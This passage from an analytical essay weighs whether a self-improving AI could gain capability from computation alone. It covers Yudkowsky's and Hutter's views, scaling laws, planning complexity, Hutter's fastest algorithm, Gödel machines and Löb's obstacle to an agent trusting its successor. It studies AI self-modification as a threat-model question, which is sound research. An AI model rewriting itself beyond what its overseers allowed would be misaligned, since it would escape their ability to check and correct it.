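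Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can reveal, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that this limit is extremely generous, because four million bits could in theory single out one of $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ equally likely hypotheses. He complains that when people hear that something has a limit, they assume the limit must be near what they are used to.

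The argument is right about the limit, but the apple is a poor example. An ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis before the first frame, including general relativity, but it gives simpler ones more weight. In three frames of ordinary video, an apple falls about two centimetres, and relativity changes this distance by less than the width of an atom. A simple rule that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate fits the frames just as well. If a program for general relativity is 500 bits longer, it has $2^{500}$ times less weight than the simple rule, and more thinking about the frames doesn't change that. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist also calls the claim wrong, or at least misleading.

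Yudkowsky could answer that a webcam shows more than an apple. Light, colours and the shape of a blade of grass all depend on physics, and an ideal reasoner would look for laws that explain them together. These details would help, but only as far as they distinguish one theory from another.

The story also shows how valuable new data is. After a brilliant civilisation has studied the first message for ten years, two main theories of it remain. The first 128 bits of the second message discredit one, and the third message forces a major change to the other. Later, the people learn a great deal from the senders' physics papers. Yudkowsky's heroes need far less data than real scientists would, but they still can't replace it entirely with thought.

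### Physics without Newton

Genewein and colleagues propose a thought experiment that supports the opposite view. In it, a company trains a modern AI model on as much text as is used today, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

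They use this example to explain the *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. It holds that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, and that this takes somebody who experiences the physical world and connects it with symbols. On this view, today's models do well on tests because they have mastered ideas that people extracted from the world over thousands of years. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier is real, but suggest that to overcome it, systems may have to learn from raw sensor data and their own interaction with the world.

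The strong form of this hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the theory in the rest of their report, in which the ideal predictor also does nothing but compute. If a concept such as force makes the data easier to predict, it will be part of some short program, and the predictor will give that program more and more weight. A barrier could still exist for present training methods, or for any affordable amount of compute, but Hutter's theory gives no reason to think that computation itself is the obstacle.

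The two thought experiments are compatible because they assume very different things. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power and a starting set of every computable hypothesis. Even the people in his story begin with modern mathematics and have ten years to study each message. Genewein and colleagues imagine a present-day model with ordinary training, much less prior knowledge and no new observations. Physicists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, during which they invented new mathematics and made many new measurements.

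So both examples could be right, and the important question would be how far a real system can move from the second towards the first. Even one that moved far would have to test its ideas, and Genewein and colleagues think this testing could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science.

### What training runs show

*Scaling laws* are the best evidence of what real systems gain from more data and compute. They are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A simple version for compute is

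$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the compute used in training and $L$ is the *loss*, the average penalty for each word or part of a word that the model has to predict. Some of the penalty, $L_\infty$, remains however much compute is available, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. Cutting it in half takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute, so the cost depends very strongly on the exponent $\alpha$. The values below are examples, combined with the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that effective compute grows about tenfold a year:

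| Exponent $\alpha$ | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Time at tenfold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times as much | 6 years |
| 0.10 | about 1,000 times as much | 3 years |
| 0.15 | about 100 times as much | 2 years |

With any of these exponents, each halving of the loss multiplies the required compute by the same factor, so steady progress depends on exponential growth in effective compute. Scaling laws relate compute to performance, which Hutter's theory does not, but they predict the loss rather than intelligence. A small drop in the loss could bring a major new ability or little noticeable change. According to Genewein and colleagues, scaling laws have predicted the performance of much larger models from the same family remarkably well, but have failed in some other settings.

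The same kind of formula shows how far a model falls short of the ideal predictor. The ideal predictor's total excess penalty is at most about $K$ bits, so its average over $n$ observations is at most $K/n$. Doubling the data halves this limit. If a model's reducible loss falls with the 0.3 power of its data, halving that loss takes ten times as much data. A better learning algorithm could close part of this gap without new data or hardware. Yudkowsky expects an AI to find this kind of improvement in itself.

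More compute is also of limited use if the data doesn't grow with it. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that outperformed larger models trained on too little data for their size. Collections of cleaned-up text have reached three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and models are growing faster than the supply of new text. They cite a 2024 estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images, audio and video may last longer, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

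One way around this *data wall* is for models to produce their own training data. Simply training each model on the previous model's output can make them stagnate or even get worse. It works better if a model first uses extra compute to improve its answers and the next model learns from the improved ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way from games against itself. Models can also practise on artificial tasks whose results a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often consist of such tasks, have begun to use as much compute as the original training on text, or more.

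Data of this kind would be worthless to the ideal predictor, because it follows from what the predictor already has. The rules of Go, for example, imply the best move in every position. A real program can't work out all these implications at once, so it learns something from playing millions of games, much as calculating $\pi$ helped the predictor with its digits. But if a simulator's rules are wrong, practicing in it won't reveal the mistake. Genewein and colleagues therefore have good reason to expect the data wall to slow AI down without stopping it, at least in fields with reliable simulators or checkers. Their case is weaker for fields that have neither.

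Text also has a weakness as training for action. Genewein and colleagues mention that records of what other people did can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. For example, a doctor's notes might show that patients who got a treatment did worse, because the doctor gave it only to the sickest. A model that predicts the notes accurately can still choose badly when it has to treat a patient. It may have to take some actions itself to learn what effects they have.

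### Where thinking can replace experience

For tasks that resemble a lock, the results on sample complexity support Hutter's suspicion that an agent with little information can gain only so much from extra thinking. For prediction, however, his own theory suggests that agents may still be far from that limit. If the world follows fairly simple rules, an ideal reasoner needs surprisingly little data to predict it, and today's systems might be able to learn much more from the data they already have. Yudkowsky therefore has a good reason to expect large gains from better algorithms on fixed hardware, though this doesn't show how hard those algorithms are to find.

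Mathematics is the field most favourable to his view, since a proof follows from axioms and needs no observations. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These show that compute can produce new results without new measurements. They are weaker evidence about science in general, where a consistent and elegant theory can still be false.

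More computing power can also give an AI more experience if somebody can copy the environment. A thousand copies of an AI, each with its own lock set to the same code, could share their failed tries and find the code in about 524 rounds instead of 524,000. Genewein and colleagues count this ability to share experience among the main advantages of digital minds. But if there is only one lock and it accepts one try per second, the search takes about six days on average, however many copies are running. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that designs molecular factories depends on whether simulations of chemistry are accurate enough for the AI to make most of its mistakes inside a computer instead of waiting for laboratory results.

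AI research looks more like the first case, because an AI can test a change to its software by running it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for the step it most depends on, the improvement of the AI's own algorithms. But each test uses processors that the AI could otherwise use for thinking, so on fixed hardware, compute limits how much experience the AI can get.

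## How much computation a good decision needs

An agent that knows exactly how its environment works still has to decide what to do. Its *planning efficiency* is how little computation it needs to choose a good action, given what it knows. Hutter's theory ignores this computation because it assumes AIXI can consider every possible future without limit. Yudkowsky's argument has to account for it, since an AI on fixed hardware can plan better only by using each operation more effectively.

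### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that considers every move and every reply has to examine 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines of play. Each further move multiplies the number by 35, so looking $d$ moves ahead means examining $35^d$ lines. For six moves, three by each player, that is about 1.8 billion.

Extra compute therefore extends the horizon very slowly. A computer twice as fast can look $\ln 2 / \ln 35 \approx 0.2$ of a move further ahead, and one a thousand times as fast can look less than two moves further.

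*Alpha-beta pruning*, a standard method in chess programs, finds an equally good move with less computation. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then considers another move and finds that it would lose its queen to the first reply it examines. It can reject that move without examining the other 34 replies, because the first reply alone makes it worse than the move already found.

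The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves, and the worst order saves nothing. If the program always examines the strongest move first, it needs only enough lines to prove that its estimate is neither too high nor too low. To prove that the estimate is not too high, it can consider just one move on each of its own turns, but it must consider every move the opponent might play. The opponent has three turns in six moves, so this takes $35^3$ = 42,875 lines. Proving that the estimate is not too low takes another 42,875, with one move for the opponent on each turn and every possible move for the program. One line belongs to both sets, so the total is 85,749.

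| Moves ahead | Every line | Alpha-beta at its best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 11 | 97 quadrillion | 1.9 billion |

Looking eleven moves ahead with alpha-beta means examining about 3% more lines of play than looking six moves ahead without it. Without alpha-beta, the program would need a computer about 50 million times as fast to look eleven moves ahead in the time it takes to look six. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the speedup would take 44 years. Alpha-beta also makes later hardware more useful, because each doubling of speed adds about 0.4 of a move instead of 0.2. Both points support Yudkowsky, who expects large gains from better algorithms and thinks they are worth more on bigger computers.

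But a program can make this gain only once. Any method that proves its estimate by examining final positions must examine at least as many lines as alpha-beta does at its best, and that number still grows by a factor of about 5.9 per move. Chess programs kept improving after alpha-beta, as the comparison of Deep Blue with Deep Rybka 3 shows, but they needed other ideas, such as better judgement of positions and less time spent on unpromising moves. An AI that improves its own planning would also need to keep finding new ideas, and one huge gain is weak evidence that many more remain.

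### Planning with a simulator

Chess moves have certain results, but most actions don't. A robot that pushes a cup could leave it in any of countless positions, so even one step ahead there are too many outcomes to list. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a planner can ignore almost all of them. It needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly chosen next state. The planner then works as follows:

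1. From the current state, try each of the $k$ actions $C$ times in the simulator.
2. Do the same from every state reached, down to a depth of $H$ steps.
3. Working back from the end, estimate each action's value by averaging over its $C$ samples, and assume that the agent will take the best action in each state.

This takes about $(kC)^H$ calls to the simulator, however many states the environment has. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people it asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. But the number of calls still grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions ($k = 2$) and ten samples of each ($C = 10$), looking five steps ahead ($H = 5$) takes about 3 million calls, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 10 trillion.

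The proof requires far more samples. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards are discounted to give an effective horizon of ten steps. To guarantee a result within 10% of the highest possible total, the formula requires more than $10^{870}$ calls for a single decision.

Kearns and colleagues also prove that some exponential growth in computation is unavoidable for a planner that can learn about its environment only through a simulator. Their example is a path that forks $H$ times, with a reward at one of the $2^H$ ends, or about a million ends for 20 forks. The planner can't tell from the simulator where the reward is without reaching it, so it has to try the ends until it finds the right one. The problem is the same as the combination lock, except that each try uses computation instead of experience.

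Most environments have features that a planner can use to reduce computation, and Kearns and colleagues list several ways to do this. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the running time to about its square root, which is roughly what alpha-beta achieves at its best. A planner can also merge identical states that it reaches by different routes. If only 10,000 states are reachable, no level of the tree needs more than 10,000 entries, so planning 50 steps ahead needs at most 500,000 entries.

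A long horizon doesn't by itself require much computation, because different futures can merge into the same states. With a complete list of states and their transition probabilities, a planner can work backward through the list once for each step, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. For 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, that is about 5 million multiplications. The computation grows exponentially when futures keep branching into states the planner hasn't met before.

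A robot may never reach the same position twice, so its planner has few identical states to merge. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) instead let different actions share the same sampled futures. Their planner draws one set of possible states for each step and evaluates every action against the whole set, weighting each state by how likely the action is to lead there. With 1,000 states per step and ten actions per state, planning 50 steps ahead requires computing about 500 million weights. A search tree of that depth would have $10^{50}$ branches even with one sample per action.

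Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the number of samples needed can grow only polynomially with the horizon if, among other conditions, the futures of different actions overlap enough and similar actions have similar values. In simulated control tasks with long horizons, their planner did much better than planners that build trees. The planner would not help on the forking path, where every choice leads somewhere different.

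### Monte Carlo tree search

The technique that Veness, Hutter and colleagues used to plan in MC-AIXI-CTW is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. It builds its tree gradually, by simulating one game after another. In each position, the classic version, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{m_i}}$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average result of move $i$ so far, $m_i$ is how often the search has tried it, and $m$ is how often the search has reached the position. The square root is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that in 1,000 visits, one move has averaged 0.6 over 900 tries and another 0.4 over 100 tries. Their totals are 0.72 and 0.77, so the search tries the weaker-looking move next. Over time it spends most of its simulations on good moves. It is also an anytime algorithm.

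UCT's long-run guarantees look good, but they can take an extremely large number of simulations to apply. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, note that the total reward UCT loses to inferior moves eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulations. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) cautions that the original argument for UCT relied on a statistical assumption that is unlikely to hold in general.

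To show this, Coquelin and Munos used a chain of $D$ steps where the player can stop or go on at each step. If $D$ is 10, stopping at once earns 0.9, stopping one step later earns 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the last step. A player who never stops earns 1, the best result. But each later stop earns less than the one before, so the search keeps going back to the early stops.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an error in the original proof and extended it to the search rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. With this rule, the number of simulations before the search first reaches the best result is at least

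$$2^{2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD) \rfloor}}$$

where $c$ sets the size of the bonus. For $D = 20$ and $c = 2$ this is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, while checking every line of a 20-step game with two choices per step takes about a million. (The example printed in the paper is larger still, but it doesn't follow from the formula.) UCT can do even worse.

The proof assumes that the search starts with no preference between stopping and continuing. In AlphaZero, a trained network suggests which moves to try, and a network that had learned to favour continuing could guide the search past the early exits. The result shows how badly a clever search can do when its hints are misleading. An agent that has learned little about its environment could therefore waste almost any amount of compute.

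### When part of the state is hidden

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only imperfect signs of the state. Chess doesn't have this uncertainty, because both players can see the whole board. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) introduces POMDPs with the examples of a Battleship player, who has to guess where the other player's ships are, and a parent, who has to guess whether a baby is hungry from its fussing and the time since its last feed. AIXI always plans under this kind of uncertainty, and so do most agents in the real world.

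Hidden states make planning much harder. The agent can't choose an action by looking up the current state, so it may have to consider everything it has seen. With ten possible observations per step, there are $10^{20}$ sequences after 20 steps. The agent could instead keep a probability for each hidden state, but it would then need a plan for every combination of probabilities.

Dobson and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that exact planning of this kind is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for all such problems. Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard in general.

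Planning is easier when observations are informative. Dobson and colleagues require only that an agent could guess the hidden state from its latest observation with some minimum probability of being right, whatever the state is. If that probability is 10%, the chance that the last 132 guesses were all wrong is less than one in a million. The agent never learns which guess was right, but it can plan almost optimally with a compact summary of recent steps. Golowich and colleagues had reached a similar result under a stricter condition in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022).

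In both results, the running time is *quasipolynomial*, which means roughly that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Even the smaller number is far too large in practice, so the problems these results cover are easier than the rest but still impractical to solve.

The condition points to another way to save compute. As Dobson and colleagues note, parents can't change how a baby gets hungry, but they can measure how much milk it drinks. Better instruments can reduce the computation a decision needs while also making it better informed, so an agent may sometimes gain more from a new sensor than from a faster computer.

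### Worst cases and ordinary problems

The forking path is hard partly because the planner can't look inside the simulator. If it could read the simulator's code, it might see at once where the reward is. Computer scientists study how much this can help with problems such as *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT problem has $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of up to three variables, and at least one of those variables must have the value given. The task is to choose values that satisfy every condition. The solver can see all the conditions, but trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts.

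The *exponential time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, no algorithm can solve every such problem in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. Researchers have based hundreds of hardness results on it, including a proof by Golowich and colleagues that no algorithm can solve their planning problem much faster than quasipolynomial time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had produced an algorithm that disproves the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an independent review.

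Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the disproof and give the running time of both algorithms as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, if an unproven conjecture from 1990 is true. The conjecture implies that no algorithm for 3-SAT can bring the exponent down to $n^{0.99}$, or to any other fixed power of $n$ below 1. The proof by Golowich and colleagues would have to be redone using this conjecture, but hard problems in general would remain hard.

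The new algorithms also save no time on any real problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method would be faster than the best older algorithms only on problems with about $2^{8{,}600{,}000{,}000}$ variables, while the observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. The estimate comes from a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models, but the conclusion could hold even if the estimate were off by an enormous factor. Majdoddin adds that no algorithm from a broad class built on the same approach can be faster than the older ones on problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

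The discovery is evidence for both sides of the dispute about self-improvement. Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI being able to do better computer science than people, and AI systems found algorithms that many experts had thought impossible. But an AI that adopted these algorithms would not run any faster.

Problems can also be much easier in practice than their worst cases suggest. A proof of hardness means that no fast algorithm works on every instance, but the instances people care about may still be easy. Dobson and colleagues point out that people solve many such problems efficiently because real ones have more structure. But some problems are hard even in typical instances, and encryption relies on them to keep out anyone without the key.

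Hardness results therefore leave a lot of room for better planning, but they make a general-purpose shortcut unlikely. A planner saves compute by using regularities in its problem, such as overlapping futures or informative observations, and it has to know about them first. To plan much better in chemistry, business and engineering, an AI might have to learn different shortcuts for each.

### Learned search in Hex

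Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument for scaling based on computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use growing compute tend to win in the end. If intelligence is largely search, more compute means more search and so more intelligence. They object that brute force fails outside toy problems, and that search has become more efficient through better starting assumptions, rules of thumb, simplified models and learned estimates of how good a position is.

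Experiments with board games show how much a learned search improves with more compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board with stones. In AlphaZero, the network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network then learns from the improved play. Jones varied network size, training length and board size, which ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. To evaluate the networks, Jones saved 2,800 versions of them and matched these against each other about 700 million times.

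The best networks gained about 500 rating points for every tenfold increase in training compute, across the range from random to perfect play. That is about 150 points per doubling, so a player with twice the compute of its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games or slightly more. Within that range, ratings therefore grew with the logarithm of compute.

The computation needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board got one row and one column larger. Training for a 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on a single graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 300 days. This growth is exponential, but far slower than the growth in the number of ways to fill the board. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, so that number is multiplied by $3^{17}$, or about 129 million. A learned search can evidently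 skip nearly all of the extra possibilities.

Jones also varied how much the networks searched when they played. With ten times as much training compute, a network could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of a single position. Whether the extra training saves compute overall depends on how often the agent plays, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose that extra training raises the training compute from $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ operations and reduces the search from 2 billion to 130 million operations per move. The extra training then saves compute overall after about 48 million moves. An agent should therefore put extra compute into search if it has one very important decision to make, and into training if it will make millions of similar ones.

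Once each network was trained, more search helped a lot at first and then progressively less. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to one network's results with different amounts of search at play time and extrapolated the gains accurately. That network's search used about 4 million operations per position, so the largest search Jones tested, 512 positions, would take about 2 billion operations per move. The diminishing gains are a problem for the idea that a fixed program can keep improving just by computing for longer, although gains must eventually stop in any game where perfect play is possible.

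The gains also differ between games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) measures them by an exponent, which is about 1.3 for Jones's results in Hex. With this exponent, doubling the compute multiplies the odds of winning by $2^{1.3}$, or about 2.5. The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, another game about making rows, were much lower. An exponent of 0.5, for example, would give a player with twice the compute only 59% of the points. The difference may come from the games or from the design of the networks, so the Hex figures shouldn't be treated as a general rule for how much ability extra compute adds.

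### More computation per answer

Jones noticed that the results in Hex resemble a simple contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, which is about the rate seen in the experiment.

Language models can use compute in a similar way, by making many attempts at a question and keeping the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance with 100 attempts and a 99.996% chance with 1,000. A model that solves it once in a million attempts has a 0.1% chance with 1,000.

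Over a large set of problems, repeated attempts can produce steady gains from exponentially growing compute. Suppose the model solves one group of problems once in ten attempts, an equally large group once in a hundred, another once in a thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve about the same number of additional problems. The gains flatten once the model essentially never solves the problems that remain.

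The calculation assumes that something can recognise a correct answer. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can test some kinds of code automatically. Without such a check, the most common answer among the model's attempts could be used, but this can be less accurate than a single attempt. If 30% of the attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, a single attempt is right 30% of the time, while the most common answer among thousands is almost always wrong.

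Checking matters even more for long chains of reasoning, which *reasoning models* write out before they answer. If each step is correct 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps only 0.004%. With a reliable check after every step, the model can repeat only the steps that fail, and 1,000 correct steps take about 1,010 attempts. The computation needed then grows in proportion to the length of the chain rather than exponentially. This suggests that extra thinking should help most in mathematics and programming, where steps can often be checked, and much less where only the final outcome shows whether a plan was good. Genewein and colleagues list robust planning among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

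Computation per answer is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. At that fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Prices for reaching a given score on standard tests have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in the studies they cite. But lower prices add little search depth when the computation needed grows exponentially with depth. In chess without pruning, four times as much computation extends the search by about 0.4 of a move.

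Larger models can make longer thinking harder, presumably because each step of reasoning takes more computation, so Genewein and colleagues expect model sizes to grow more slowly. But they note that a large enough model can store solutions once it has computed them. AlphaZero relies on this, because its network learns from the results of each search and gives the next search a better start.

This loop uses compute to improve the program that will use the compute next, so it resembles, on a modest scale, the process Yudkowsky describes. In Hex, it took networks from random moves to perfect play without human examples. But each network's progress in Jones's experiments eventually levelled off, and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* also found that more training eventually stopped helping a network of a given size. AlphaZero can change what its network has learned,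 but not the network's size or the rules it uses to search and learn.

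## Whether an agent gains by rewriting itself

AlphaZero's fixed rules would not be much of a handicap if a fixed program could do almost as well as one that redesigns itself. Hutter (2002) proved a result of this kind in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The paper describes a fixed program that solves any precisely specified problem and, when the problem is large enough, does so almost as fast as the fastest program with a proof of its correctness and speed.

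### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Suppose somebody has a slow but correct program, such as the schoolbook method for multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices). For tables with $n$ rows it takes about $2n^3$ operations. Hutter's algorithm treats this program as the definition of a right answer and looks for faster programs that give the same answers. It runs three processes side by side:

1. With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all possible proofs, shorter ones first. When a proof shows that some program always gives the same answers as the original and never exceeds a certain time limit, it adds the program to a list. The limit is a formula that depends on the input.
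2. With another 10%, it works out these limits for the current input, to see which program on the list has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the best program found so far. It gives the program one step, then two, four, eight and so on, starting again each time with whichever program is then the best, until one finishes.

For any program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time on an input $x$ is at most

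$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p .$$

Here $t_p(x)$ is the program's time limit, $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate it, and $c_p$ covers the search for the proof. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Its runs double in length, so together they take less than twice as long as the last one, which may take almost twice as long as the program needs. The total is up to four times the necessary time, and since the process gets only 80% of the computer, the factor becomes $4/0.8 = 5$.

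In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in a number of operations proportional to $n^{2.81}$. On large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of five of Strassen's method even if nobody had discovered it. The same holds for any faster method that is still undiscovered, as long as it has a proof.

The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the input, but they can be astronomically large. For a proof of $L$ bits, $c_p$ is roughly $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$ steps, leaving out a further constant:

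| Length of the proof | $c_p$ in steps | Time at $10^{18}$ steps per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 bits | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 4 minutes |
| 100 bits | $10^{36}$ | 32 billion years |
| 1,000 bits | $10^{309}$ | about $10^{283}$ years |

A hundred bits is far too short for a proof about any interesting program. Even if such a proof existed and led to a program ten times as fast as the original, the guarantee would ensure a time saving only on jobs that took the original more than $2 \times 10^{36}$ steps.

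Hutter calls these constants "tremendous" and suggests ways to reduce them. A cleverer theorem prover could replace the blind search, and a system that solves the same problem repeatedly needs to search only once, because the proofs don't depend on the input. But he ends the paper leaning towards the view that searches for the fastest programs in the long run tend to produce programs that are slow on inputs of practical size.

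The theorem also applies only to problems with an exact specification. Running a company has no such specification, and Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems the theorem "does not help at all". The theorem does not cover programs that work well without a proof, so it would exclude most trained neural networks.

In the limit, the theorem supports Hutter's view that a good fixed algorithm needs only more compute. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns what an AI could do in hours or years on existing computers. In a year at $10^{18}$ steps per second, Hutter's algorithm would get through all proofs up to about 70 bits long, or nine characters. People find faster algorithms much sooner because they have learned where to look, and AI systems now find them too. Genewein and colleagues include faster matrix multiplication among the results of AI systems that evolve programs. At realistic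 scales, most of the gain comes from searching better, and Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to improve its search.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory Hutter was working in at the time, objected that the proof search in Hutter's algorithm can never improve. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) puts the resulting slowdown at typically far more than $10^{1000}$. Schmidhuber also points out that the algorithm proves more than it needs to, because it looks for programs that are correct for every possible input even when only one input matters.

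His alternative is the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment and what counts as success, such as the total reward it can expect in the rest of its life.
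2. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs and propose changes to the machine's code.
3. The machine makes a change only after it has proved that changing now leads to more success than keeping its present code and searching further.

The last condition is strict because a machine that keeps its present code may find a better change later, so the value of waiting includes every change it might find. A proof therefore shows that the proposed change is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, though only relative to the machine's axioms and its current proof searcher.

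Suppose the machine starts out running AIXI*tl*, which has to finish a very long search for proofs before it takes its first action. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever always brings a reward, a short proof shows that the machine should give up the search and start pressing. AIXI*tl* itself would carry on searching. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes, and from then on the machine finds further proofs sooner. This is the loop Yudkowsky describes, except that every step needs a proof. (Improvement needn't mean more intelligence. If the best the machine can do is press the lever forever, it may delete its proof searcher.)

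Schmidhuber's criticism of Hutter also applies to his own machine until it finds its first useful change. The initial proof searcher divides its time among all proof-writing programs and gives longer ones exponentially less. If the programming language has 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about $1/10^{34}$ of the time. Schmidhuber accepts that the initial search has only the same kind of long-run guarantee as Hutter's, but argues that this need not matter once the machine has found a good rewrite. That is true, but nothing guarantees that the machine finds one within its lifetime, and the optimality theorem holds even for a Gödel machine that never proves anything.

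The machine must also ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks people couldn't do much without a proof either. But engineers constantly adopt improvements because they do well in tests, and hardly anybody proves that a new version of a program will be better over its whole life.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter said that one could start the Gödel machine with AIXI*tl* and let it find faster and faster versions that provably do the same job. AIXI itself could not be the starting program because it is incomputable. Hutter therefore accepts that rewriting can help any agent with limited computing power. He and Yudkowsky differ over how much it helps, and neither the Gödel machine nor Hutter's fastest algorithm comes with an estimate of the gain at practical scales.

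### Trusting a successor

In his 2002 paper, Hutter mentions a problem that Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him. The formal system that the algorithm uses for its proofs can't prove the algorithm correct. Such a proof would also show that the system contains no contradictions, and Kurt Gödel had proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

An agent that rewrites itself runs into a similar problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and is considering a successor that uses the same axioms but thinks faster. The agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because working them out would take the thinking it wants the successor to do. Instead, it seems to need a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really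 is safe. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this guarantee out. Let $T$ be the formal system that both agents use and $\varphi$ any claim. If $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", it can already prove $\varphi$. The proof goes as follows:

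1. Construct a sentence $\psi$ that means "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Gödel's methods allow sentences to refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Since $T$ can check proofs, it also proves that it proves $\psi$. Together these give a proof of $\varphi$.
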